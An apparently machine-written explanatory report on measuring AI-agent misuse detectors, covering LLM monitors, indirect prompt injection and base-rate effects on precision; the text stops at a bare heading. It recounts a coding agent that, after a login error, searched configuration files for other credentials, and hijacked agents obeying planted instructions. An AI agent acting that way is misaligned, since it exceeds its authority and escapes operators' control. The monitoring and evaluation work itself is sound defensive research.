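# Evaluating anomaly detection for misuse of deployed AI agents: metrics, false alarms and rare unsafe actions

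## What is being detected, and how detectors work

Anomaly detection for AI agents is the automated search of agents' activity records for behaviour that their operators would not expect. Its main purpose is to find misuse, meaning use of an agent's access for something that its operator or user did not authorise. An evaluation of a detector measures how much of the misuse it catches and how many of its alerts are false alarms. Both are hard to measure because nearly all of an agent's activity in normal use is probably harmless, and the few cases of misuse are hard to find, even for the evaluator.

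An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools as well as producing text. For example, an agent connected to a hospital's record system can look up a patient's potassium result and, if it is low, draft the order for treatment, whereas a chatbot can only describe the treatment. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests such agents in a simulated record system, with 300 tasks written by physicians and the de-identified profiles of 100 patients. A newer benchmark, *PhysicianBench* (2026), also gives agents tools for creating appointments and messages to patients.

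One of the MedAgentBench tasks asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, to order a replacement. The dosing instruction is 10 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for doses of salts) by mouth for every 0.1 mmol/L below the target of 3.5. For a patient at 3.2, a correct run could go like this, with invented values:

| Step | Action | Tool's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search patients by name and date of birth | One match, with a record number |
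| 2 | Search that patient's laboratory results for potassium | 3.2 mmol/L, this morning |
| 3 | Create a medication order: oral potassium, 30 mEq | Order received |

Each row holds one action, meaning a single tool call. A session's actions and responses, in order, make up its trajectory. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents a trajectory as τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), where each step sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ) holds the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed to it and the response. Some records also include the reasoning the agent wrote before each call.

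### Misuse, error and harm

Misuse can start with the user. For example, a hospital clerk asks an agent for a neighbour's test results, and the agent, which has access to everyone's results, fetches them.

Misuse can also start with an outsider without direct access to the agent, who plants instructions in a document, web page or e-mail that the agent will later read. The agent then follows them as if they came from its user. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. The attacker whom Abbasi and colleagues consider controls only the content that a tool returns, and has no access to the agent's model or the detector. However, the hijacked agent has to act through its tools to serve the attacker, and those calls end up in the record.

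An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone prompting it to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's log in which its coding agent hit a login error and, rather than ask for permission, began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour because the agent was trying to finish the user's task, and it lists models that pursue their own goals as a separate category. Both count as misuse in this report because nobody authorised the action.

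Honest error is something else: the agent does the job that it has authority to do, and does it wrong. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, sorts clinical errors into eight types:

- acting on the wrong patient
- a dose ten times too high or too low
- a swapped unit
- an order that contradicts the laboratory result
- a skipped laboratory check
- a misreported value
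- an order reported as placed but never sent
- a wrong code for a drug, test or referral

The harm in these cases can be severe even though no one wants anything improper. Ghafouri's severity rules, which clinicians have not reviewed, put a tenfold overdose in the highest tier, for permanent harm and death. "Unsafe action" is the broader term, covering any action that could cause harm, whether through misuse or error.

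The distinction matters to anyone reading test results, since a high score on dosing errors is not evidence that a detector can catch hijacked agents. The record doesn't always show the difference. A search for the wrong patient's results leaves the same entry whether the clerk made a slip or was curious about a neighbour. Anthropic avoids the problem by blocking dangerous actions whatever their cause, which is reasonable for a system that blocks actions, but an investigator deciding what to do about the clerk still needs to know why the search was made.

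Anomalous and harmful are also different properties, and a run can have either without the other. The potassium run in the table is ordinary and harmless. If the agent had repeated the laboratory search six times before ordering, the run would have been odd, but no patient would have been worse off. The definition in *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would still class that run as an anomaly, because it includes any trajectory for which a shorter one reaches the same outcome. A run in which the agent pages through the results of every patient on a ward and mails them to an outside address is both odd and harmful. The clerk's request is harmful but not odd, because it produces one search and one response, just like the legitimate lookups around it.

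An anomaly detector finds harmful sessions only when they are also unusual. It raises false alarms on odd but harmless sessions and misses harmful ones that look ordinary. Making the detector more sensitive is an inefficient way to catch the missed sessions, because they look no different from the harmless sessions around them. For example, detecting that a clerk opened a patient's record improperly takes further information, such as whether the clerk had any work to do on that patient's case.

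In the older literature on intrusion detection, which deals with attacks on computers and networks, "misuse detection" meant matching activity against known attack patterns, and "anomaly detection" was a rival method that looked for departures from normal behaviour. In newer usage, misuse is the thing to find, and anomaly detection is one way of finding it. Current products use both methods. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for specific suspicious events, such as a command that searches an agent's environment for Google Cloud credentials, which would count as misuse detection in the older sense. Google's anomaly detector for agents is a separate product, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes the two as working side by side.

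### Kinds of detector

Every detector takes some part of the trajectory as input and returns a judgement. Detectors differ in which part they use and where their standard of bad behaviour comes from.

In rule-based detection, a person writes the standard in advance. Ghafouri uses a rule-based checker that passes or fails each trajectory. It tests, among other things, whether the action concerns the right patient, whether the required laboratory check preceded the order, whether the dose is correct, and whether the order the agent claims to have placed matches the one it submitted. Such checks are easy to run and explain, but they cover only what their author thought of.

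A statistical baseline reduces each session to a few numbers and measures how far these are from the numbers for ordinary traffic, so it needs no list of offences. Abbasi and colleagues use numbers such as the length of the trajectory, the variety of tools, the share of calls that write rather than read, and the length of the responses. They feed these to a classifier trained on labelled attacks, whereas a pure baseline would need only normal sessions. The output is a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the detector raises an alert. This method can miss a harmful action that leaves the numbers unchanged. In the potassium example, an order for 300 mEq produces the same number of calls to the same tools as an order for 30 mEq.

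Trained trajectory models read the sequence of steps in a run and learn from examples to tell good runs from bad ones. For TrajAD, Liu and colleagues took correct trajectories, corrupted one step in each, and had a language model continue from that step so that the rest of the run stayed consistent with the mistake. They then trained a small language model on the resulting 63,484 trajectories, half normal and half anomalous. The detector takes the trajectory so far, classifies it as normal or anomalous, and gives the number of the first bad step so that the agent can retry from there. The anomalous examples are all procedural failures, such as wrong parameters, loops and carrying on after the task is done. They include no attacks, which limits what the detector can have learnt about misuse.

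An LLM monitor is a language model that checks an agent's actions for unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. Written instructions define what it should flag, so it can work without examples of past misuse. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, takes the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. With an open model, Abbasi and colleagues also derived a score from the probability that the model assigned to the answer "true".

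Designers must decide what to show the monitor. Anthropic gives its monitor the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's commentary and the tools' responses. Removing the commentary prevents the agent from persuading the monitor to approve something, and removing the responses prevents instructions planted in them from reaching the monitor directly. Anthropic accepts that the monitor therefore cannot tell whether the agent found an identifier in a query result or made it up. This may well be a good trade for a coding agent, but it looks like a bad one for the potassium order, since a monitor that sees "30 mEq" without the laboratory result of 3.2 cannot check the dose.

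### A deployed example

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection combines two of these methods. Google announced it in April 2026 and in September was offering it in private preview, to customers who apply for access. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), with entries up to 23 November, list no wider release.

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and lightweight machine-learning models first flag unusual sessions. A language model then examines those sessions and returns a verdict with a plain-language explanation. A further layer can examine individual tool calls and their parameters. Screening sessions first saves money because the expensive language model reads only a fraction of the traffic. However, misuse that the initial screening misses goes undetected, because the language model never examines those sessions.

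Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user asking an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails, and no explicit policy forbids the behavior. The first pass flags the session for its volume and repetition, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The resulting alert has "critical" severity and a probability of 95%. The demonstration is persuasive, but an employee doing an annual stock count might well produce much the same trajectory.

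That 95% is a confidence score, which Google Cloud defines as the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that a particular session contains a true anomaly. It is not an error rate. Checking whether 95 in every 100 sessions with that score really are anomalies would require a test against cases with known answers. Neither the product overview nor Help Net Security's account reports such a test, and there seem to be no published error rates for the product. Google says it is working on letting customers write their own detectors and check their accuracy on past traffic.

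### Before or after, action or session

A detector can check an action before it runs or analyse it afterwards. Anthropic's monitor evaluates tool calls before they run and can refuse them, but it skips actions that Anthropic considers low-risk, such as reading files. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that several of its plans now work this way unless the user changes the setting. Google's detector analyses logs outside the agent's live path, so it neither slows the agent down nor stops the action under analysis. However, an application can use the findings to block later calls in the same session.

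The same recall figure therefore means different things in different settings. Abbasi and colleagues, who study audits of finished sessions, point out that recall there counts hijacks identified afterwards, not actions prevented. In a hospital, an audit can still protect the patient if the agent only drafts the potassium order and the audit finishes before a physician signs it. If the order goes straight to the pharmacy, the audit may come too late. A blocker has less information than an auditor because it must decide before the trajectory is complete.

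Detectors also differ in whether they evaluate single actions or whole sessions. AlignmentCheck evaluates single actions, and its released rule flags a session if any action in it is flagged, so small error rates add up across a session. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 50 actions has about a 40% chance of an alert (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Scoring whole sessions avoids this and can also detect patterns that no single action shows, such as the export of the catalogue 100 items at a time, but the reviewer then has to find the offending step. Per-action and per-session error rates must be converted to the same unit before they can be compared.

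### The four outcomes

Whatever the unit, each case in a test is either unsafe or harmless, and the detector either raises an alert or does not. Take a made-up test with 100 unsafe and 100 harmless sessions:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe session | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives (misses) |
| Harmless session | 10 false positives (false alarms) | 90 true negatives |

Three rates come out of this table:

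- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags: 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate, or false-negative rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 10 / (10 + 90) = 10%.
- Precision, which medicine calls positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are true: 80 / (80 + 10), or about 89%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, so a developer can measure them on separate sets of cases. Anthropic did this for its full system, which missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, a recall of 83%, and blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by employees. These figures are more informative than most vendors', but 52 cases is a small sample for estimating recall. Neither figure gives the system's precision, the share of its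 blocks that are justified. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on the ratio of unsafe to harmless actions. It falls sharply when unsafe actions are rare, because harmless actions then trigger most of the alerts.

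## Why accuracy misleads when unsafe actions are rare

Suppose a hospital's agent takes 100,000 actions a month, and 10 of them are unsafe. The prevalence, or share of actions that are unsafe, is then 0.01%.

The hospital compares two detectors. The first never raises an alert. It is right about all 99,990 harmless actions and wrong about the 10 unsafe ones, so its accuracy, the share of all actions that it classifies correctly, is 99.99%. The second has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and produces these results in an average month:

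| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 1,000 | 98,990 | 99,990 |

The second detector classifies 98,999 actions correctly, so its accuracy is about 99.0%. The detector that finds nothing has a higher accuracy than the one that finds nine out of ten unsafe actions.

Accuracy misleads when unsafe actions are rare because it gives every action the same weight, and nearly all the actions are harmless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy as a measure for this reason. Correctly ignoring harmless traffic is worth nothing to a defender, whereas a successful attack costs $3.92 million on average, by the figure Erbacher uses. A detector is more accurate than one that never raises an alert only if more than half of its alerts are true, because each true alert removes one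 error and each false alarm adds one.

The second detector raises about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are true, so its precision is 0.9%. Still, a flagged action is about 89 times as likely to be unsafe as one picked at random, and reviewers would have to read only 1,009 alerts instead of 100,000 actions. At 12 alerts an hour, the pace Erbacher assumes for security analysts, the review would take 84 hours a month. A hospital might accept that workload for an after-the-fact audit, but it would be much less likely to accept a blocker that wrongly stopped 1,000 actions a month.

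### The precision formula

The same calculation works for any detector. Call the number of actions N, the prevalence π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. There are πN unsafe actions, and the detector flags RπN of them. There are (1 − π)N harmless actions, and it flags F(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels:

Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

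For the hospital, precision is (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or about 0.0089. A hospital ten times as busy would get ten times as many true and false alerts, so its precision would be the same.

It can be easier to think about the ratio of true alerts to false ones:

True alerts / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × R / F

Testing the detector gives the ratio of its recall to its false-alarm rate, R / F, which is 90 in this example. The odds that an action is unsafe, π / (1 − π), depend on the deployment and are 1 to 9,999 here. Multiplying the two gives about one true alert for every 111 false ones.

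Half of the alerts would be true if true alerts equalled false alarms, that is, if πR = (1 − π)F. The false-positive rate F would then be πR / (1 − π), or about 0.009%, which allows only 9 false alarms a month instead of 1,000. Catching all 10 unsafe actions at the same 1% false-positive rate would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would almost double it, to 1.8%.

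Showing that a detector has reached such a low false-positive rate also requires a large test. If the detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless actions, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is roughly 3/n. Demonstrating a rate below 0.009% would therefore take about 33,000 harmless actions without a single false alarm. A detector could raise no false alarms on a few hundred harmless actions even if its true rate were many times higher than 0.009%.

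Readers also have to check what an author means by "false alarm rate". Erbacher found papers that use the term for the share of harmless cases flagged, the share of alerts that are false, and the share of attacks missed. For the hospital's second detector, those definitions give 1%, 99% and 10%.

### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring prevalence, or base rate, when interpreting a test result. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the idea to systems that search computer logs for break-ins.

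Axelsson begins with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who do not. One person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Unsafe actions by the hospital's agent are just as rare and its detector is similarly accurate, so a flagged action also has roughly a 1% chance of being unsafe.

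The computer example is a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, and treats every 10 records as one event. That makes 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions, a prevalence of 0.002%. The formula then gives:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
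|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Missing three intrusions in ten lowers precision by only 8 percentage points. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 gives the site 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and Axelsson expects that the security officer would by then have stopped caring. Axelsson concludes that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise intrusions does. He therefore recommends judging false alarms against the number of intrusions a site expects to detect, rather than the number of harmless events.

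Prevalence also affects how much the absence of an alert should reassure us. In the hospital, 99.999% of the actions without an alert are harmless, but that figure is high mainly because 99.99% of all actions are harmless.

Axelsson compared the required false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 with published test results. The anomaly detectors tested had rates at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close, including the best performer in Lincoln Labs' evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, published a year earlier, Axelsson (1999) had doubted that even detectors with predefined rules could reach that rate with useful recall. The later paper is more cautious and adds that nobody had yet proved the standard unattainable.

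The formula is not in dispute, but Axelsson acknowledges that the numbers put into it were subjective. One was the assumption that an intrusion affects 10 records. An intruder using a stolen identity might leave traces in far more, which would raise the prevalence and give the detector more chances to catch the intrusion. The choice of unit also matters. Erbacher updates the argument for a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A false-positive share of 0.37% would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour, enough to keep nearly 37,000 analysts busy on every shift. Much of that total comes from counting each packet as a separate case, and Erbacher notes that analysing traffic by session is less problematic.

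### From actions to sessions

For agents, the usual choice is between counting actions and counting sessions. The chance of about 40% given earlier for a harmless session of 50 actions is one case of a general formula. With independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless actions is:

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 4% in a session of 10 harmless actions, 18% in one of 50 and 55% in one of 200. Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 tool calls behind the 0.4% figure include actions that normally skip the monitor, such as file reads. If they do not, the calculation should count only the actions that the monitor checks, and the chance for a typical session would be lower.

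Counting sessions instead of actions also changes the prevalence. Suppose the hospital's 100,000 actions fall into 2,000 sessions of 50, and the 10 unsafe actions occur in 10 different sessions. Prevalence rises from 0.01% of actions to 0.5% of sessions. However, the second detector's false-positive rate also rises, from 1% of harmless actions to 39% of harmless sessions. It would flag about 786 harmless sessions and 9 of the 10 unsafe ones, for a precision of 1.2%. Precision improves very little because the detector still flags the same actions. Someone who combined the session prevalence of 0.5% with the action-level false-positive rate of 1% would get a precision of 31%, which is about 26 times too high.

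False alarms in the same session are probably not independent. A harmless but unusual task can trigger the same false alarm at every step, and an agent that retries a blocked action may have it blocked again. Clustering leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged but concentrates them in fewer sessions. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 50 actions has 0.2 false alarms on average. If they always came in groups of five, only 4% of sessions would have any. If the detector flagged either every action in a session or none, the share would fall to 0.4%.

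When false alarms cluster in a few sessions, most users see fewer of them, but the few whose work sets off the detector see more. Anthropic's system stops the agent and escalates to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total. If errors were independent at a rate of 0.4%, three false denials in a row would almost never happen in a session of 50 actions, but if errors cluster, anyone with an unusual task could be interrupted regularly. Clustering also makes the published rate less certain. A rate of 0.4% in 10,000 calls means about 40 false alarms, and if those came from a handful of sessions, another sample of the same size could give a noticeably different rate.

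Missed cases can cluster in the same way. If a session contains ten unsafe actions, a detector with 90% recall and independent errors will almost certainly flag at least one. But if the detector cannot recognise that kind of misuse, it will miss all ten.

### Tests in which attacks are common

Published evaluations of agent detectors rarely show the effect of low prevalence because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agent behaviour. In the test sets that mix harmless and bad cases, attacks or anomalies make up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the eleven evaluations varies that share to measure its effect. The audit used targeted searches rather than a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

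Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions in five fields, one of them medical. The test set has 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. One detector combines the statistical baseline described earlier with counts of the calls to each tool. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random attacked session above a random harmless one, is 0.879. They set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test set, it flagged 77.1% of attacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones.

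Those rates give a precision of about 0.80 when half of the sessions are attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, precision drops to 0.076. The detector would then flag 203 of every 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 of those would be attacks. At 0.1%, precision is 0.004. AUROC is 0.879 in all three cases because it does not depend on prevalence.

A second detector, a small neural network that reads the order of the tool calls, catches fewer attacks than the first (68.2%) but flags only 4.5% of harmless sessions. At 2% prevalence, its precision is 0.238, triple that of the first detector despite the lower recall, which again illustrates Axelsson's point.

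AlignmentCheck, the LLM monitor described earlier, also raises mostly false alarms at 2% prevalence. Running on an open model with its released decision rule, it reaches a precision of 0.073 on AgentDrift and 0.096 on AgentDojo, a second benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model, precision is lower on AgentDrift, at 0.054, but higher on AgentDojo, at 0.320 (uncertainty interval 0.203 to 0.591), which may be usable. One text-based detector flagged no harmless AgentDrift sessions, but Abbasi and colleagues attribute this to artefacts of how the data were generated, and the detector did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

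Besides prevalence, the kind of harmless traffic in a deployment affects a detector's precision, because it changes the false-positive rate. AgentDrift's harmless sessions include 225 "hard negatives", which resemble unsafe sessions. The statistical detector flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. With attacks fixed at 2%, its precision would be 0.117 if every harmless session were ordinary and 0.039 if every one were a hard negative. The headline figure of 0.076 applies to a mix with 27% hard negatives. An oncology ward where very high doses are routine might produce many more hard negatives for a dose-checking detector than a general ward would.

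A test can include plenty of attacks, because recall is hard to measure without them and the formula can convert the results to any prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues had earlier tried discarding attacks until the test set reached the target prevalence, which made the uncertainty interval at 2% prevalence about two and a half times as wide. It is a mistake, however, to report precision from the test set as if it would hold in deployment. The conversion also assumes that attacks and harmless sessions trigger the detector at the same rates in deployment as in the test, which is a strong assumption when the test data are synthetic.

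Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recalculate their detector's precision for settings where failures are rarer than in their data. They study runs in which an agent fails its task without reporting an error. This is a different problem from misuse, but precision depends on prevalence in the same way. Their detector combines the agent's internal activations, its text and any tool errors, and flags runs that are far from a reference set of successful ones. In one of their datasets, 144 of the 165 runs (87%) are failures, and the detector has a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 63.2%, with the false-positive rate set at 10%. At the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs were failures, and to 0.06 if 1% were.

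A stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 5%, improves those figures to 0.38 and 0.10. But the dataset has only 21 successful runs for measuring false alarms. The reported precision and recall imply two false alarms at the first threshold and one at the second, so a single run changes the false-positive rate by almost five percentage points. Precision certainly falls a lot, but 0.25 and 0.06 are rough estimates. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human reviewers, not replace the reviewers.

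### How rare unsafe actions are in practice

All of this depends on prevalence, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure for deployed agents. Abbasi and colleagues describe successful hijacks as likely to be a "small and unknown share" of sessions, and they chose their 2% figure without measurements to support it. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of overeager behaviour but does not say how many actions it searched to find them, so we can't calculate a rate from those cases either.

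*Owner-Harm* (2026), which reports on a detector called Nous, comes closest to measuring unsafe actions. Its developers ran Nous alongside an existing rule-based system for a little over 11 days, on 30,204 calls by agents in a production system. Nous flagged 157 calls that the rules had passed as harmless, about 0.5% of the total. In most of these, an agent read information and then sent it to someone outside the owner's trusted circle.

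If all 157 were real, unsafe calls in that system would be at least 50 times as common as in the hospital example. Nous would also be a very precise detector, since the developers found only four cases in which it wrongly flagged a call that the rules had allowed. But the person who checked a sample of the cases was a developer of Nous and knew its verdict on each one. *Owner-Harm* acknowledges the risk of bias. It also cites the 99.47% agreement between Nous and the older rules as evidence that Nous does not drift from established policy. That figure has the same weakness as accuracy, because all 161 calls on which the two systems disagree make up only the remaining 0.53%.

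*Wink* (2026) reports a much higher prevalence of misbehaviour, around 29% across 42,920 recorded trajectories of coding agents in production. Its definition is very broad, though, and includes ignored instructions, endless loops and failed tool calls. Few of those would count as misuse, and many would do no harm.

*Wink* also uses language-model classifiers to count cases, and a classifier's false alarms inflate such a count. The inflation matters little when the rate is 29%, but it matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. In the hospital, the second detector flags 1% of all actions, so counting each alert as an unsafe action would overestimate prevalence a hundredfold.

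OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents suggests that unsafe actions can be much rarer. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. That is at most about one alert in 10,000 trajectories. The number of alerts cannot establish prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out whatever the monitor missed. But even if every alert was false, the false-positive rate at that severity was no more than about 0.01% per trajectory. A monitor can therefore have a false-positive rate low enough for very rare events, although these figures do not show how much recall OpenAI gave up to achieve it.

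None of these figures comes from a hospital, and their definitions and units differ too much for an average to mean anything. The formula can at least show how much the uncertainty matters. For a detector with 90% recall, precision would be:

| Prevalence | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (hospital example) | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
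| 0.1% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.5% (near the *Owner-Harm* figure) | 31% | 82% | 98% |
| 2% (Abbasi and colleagues' example) | 65% | 95% | 99% |
| 29% (*Wink*'s broad definition) | 97% | above 99% | above 99% |

As a rule of thumb, most alerts are false when the false-positive rate is higher than the prevalence. With a false-positive rate of 1%, half the alerts are false at a prevalence of about 1.1%. Misuse in the narrow sense is probably rarer than that in most deployments. If so, any detector with a false-positive rate near 1% would produce mostly false alerts. For broader kinds of misbehaviour, such as those in *Wink*, nearly all of the same detector's alerts could be correct.

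An operator can also raise the prevalence of unsafe actions among those checked by limiting the detector to riskier types of action. Suppose that 5,000 of the hospital's 100,000 actions are medication orders, and that these include 8 of the 10 unsafe actions. If the second detector checks only the orders and its error rates stay the same, it finds about 7 unsafe actions and raises 50 false alarms. Its precision rises from 0.9% to about 13%. Anthropic gains something similar by letting file reads skip its monitor. A hospital that skipped reads would miss serious misuse, such as a clerk using the agent to look up a neighbour's test results.

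## Metrics for comparing detectors

A hospital choosing between two detectors will often find that one has better recall and the other has a better false-positive rate. Researchers usually compare such detectors by a single combined number, but several such numbers are in common use, and they can rank the same detectors differently.

An invented detector makes the differences easier to see. It scores whole sessions, and at its chosen threshold it flags 90% of unsafe sessions and 5% of harmless ones. Some metrics depend on every possible threshold, so the example also needs a full set of scores. Suppose that the scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve, and that the scores of unsafe sessions follow the same curve shifted upwards by 2.93 standard deviations, which produces those two rates. Real scores are less tidy, but the pattern in the results would be similar:

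| Metric | 50% of sessions unsafe | 2% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 95% | 27% | 1.8% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.035 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Alerts per 1,000 sessions | 475 | 67 | 51 |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

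The detector is the same in all three columns. Only the share of unsafe sessions changes.

### Metrics at one threshold

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With TP for the number of true positives, FP for false positives and FN for misses:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector gets a high F1 only if most of its alerts are true and it finds most of the unsafe sessions. Eight of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited report F1 in some form.

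An F1 score means little without the prevalence of misuse in the test data. On a balanced test of 10,000 sessions, the example detector has 4,500 true positives, 250 false positives and 500 misses, so its F1 is 0.92. In 100,000 sessions at 0.1% prevalence, it has 90 true positives, 4,995 false positives and 10 misses, so its F1 is 0.035.

At low prevalence, F1 also barely reflects large differences in recall. A stricter detector with 45% recall and a 2.5% false-positive rate would find half as many unsafe sessions, but its precision would still be 1.8% and its F1 would be almost unchanged at 0.034. When precision is very low, F1 is roughly twice the precision, almost regardless of recall. A variant called F2 gives recall more weight, but that weight is set by convention, not by an estimate of the harm a missed unsafe session causes.

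The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the detector's verdict and the truth, with each coded as 0 or 1. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose alerts have no relation to the truth. Unlike F1, it includes the true negatives, TN:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

At 0.1% prevalence, the example detector has an MCC of 0.12 and the stricter one 0.085, so MCC reflects the stricter detector's lower recall. But it is hard to say what a correlation of 0.12 would mean for a hospital. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, find precision easier to interpret than MCC or F1, because a precision of 0.33 means that a third of the alerts are correct.

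The number of alerts per 1,000 sessions shows how much work a detector creates. With π for prevalence, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, as in the precision formula:

Alerts per 1,000 sessions = 1,000 × (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, this figure at 2% prevalence is 58 for the neural network that reads the order of tool calls and 324 for AlignmentCheck running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, a detector that never raises an alert has the lowest figure, so the figure is useful only alongside recall.

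### Metrics across thresholds

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write it in a form that helps with rare events:

AUROC = 1 − average false-positive rate

One minus the AUROC equals the false-positive rate averaged over thresholds set at each unsafe case's score. The statistical detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, therefore scores an attacked session below 12.1% of harmless sessions on average. Even with this seemingly high AUROC, a reviewer working down a ranked list of 100,000 sessions at 0.1% prevalence would read an average of about 12,000 harmless sessions before reaching a given attack.

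AUROC does not depend on the share of attacks in a test, so it is convenient for comparing results from tests where that share differs. It does depend on which harmless cases are in the test. AUROC compares unsafe and harmless cases drawn at random, whereas paired discrimination, used in some clinical tests, compares an unsafe run with a harmless version of the same run.

AUROC is a poor guide to a detector's performance at any one threshold. A detector with 90% recall at a 5% false-positive rate could have an AUROC anywhere from about 0.86 to 0.99, depending on its results at other thresholds. Many of those thresholds are irrelevant, since few hospitals would run a detector that flags 40% of harmless sessions.

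Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate avoids this problem. The evaluator picks a false-positive rate that the operator could accept, such as 1%, finds the threshold that produces it, and reports recall at that threshold. The example detector finds 73% of unsafe sessions at a 1% false-positive rate and 43% at 0.1%. Of the eleven audited evaluations, only LlamaFirewall's reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

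The metric needs a lot of harmless data, as does any measurement of a low false-positive rate. The choice of rate also matters, because at 0.1% prevalence the example detector's precision would be 7% at a 1% false-positive rate and 30% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The evaluator should choose the threshold on separate data, because a threshold tuned to the test set makes the result look too good. Even then, the threshold can miss its target. The neural network that Abbasi and colleagues tested caught 68% of the attacks in the test instead of the target of 80%.

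The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The area under it, AUPRC, is usually computed as average precision, with the thresholds numbered k from strictest to loosest:

Average precision = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) weights each gain in recall by the precision at that point. A detector that scores sessions at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of unsafe sessions, so an AUPRC of 0.35 is far better than random when 0.1% of sessions are unsafe but worse than random when half of them are.

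### Reweighting to a stated prevalence

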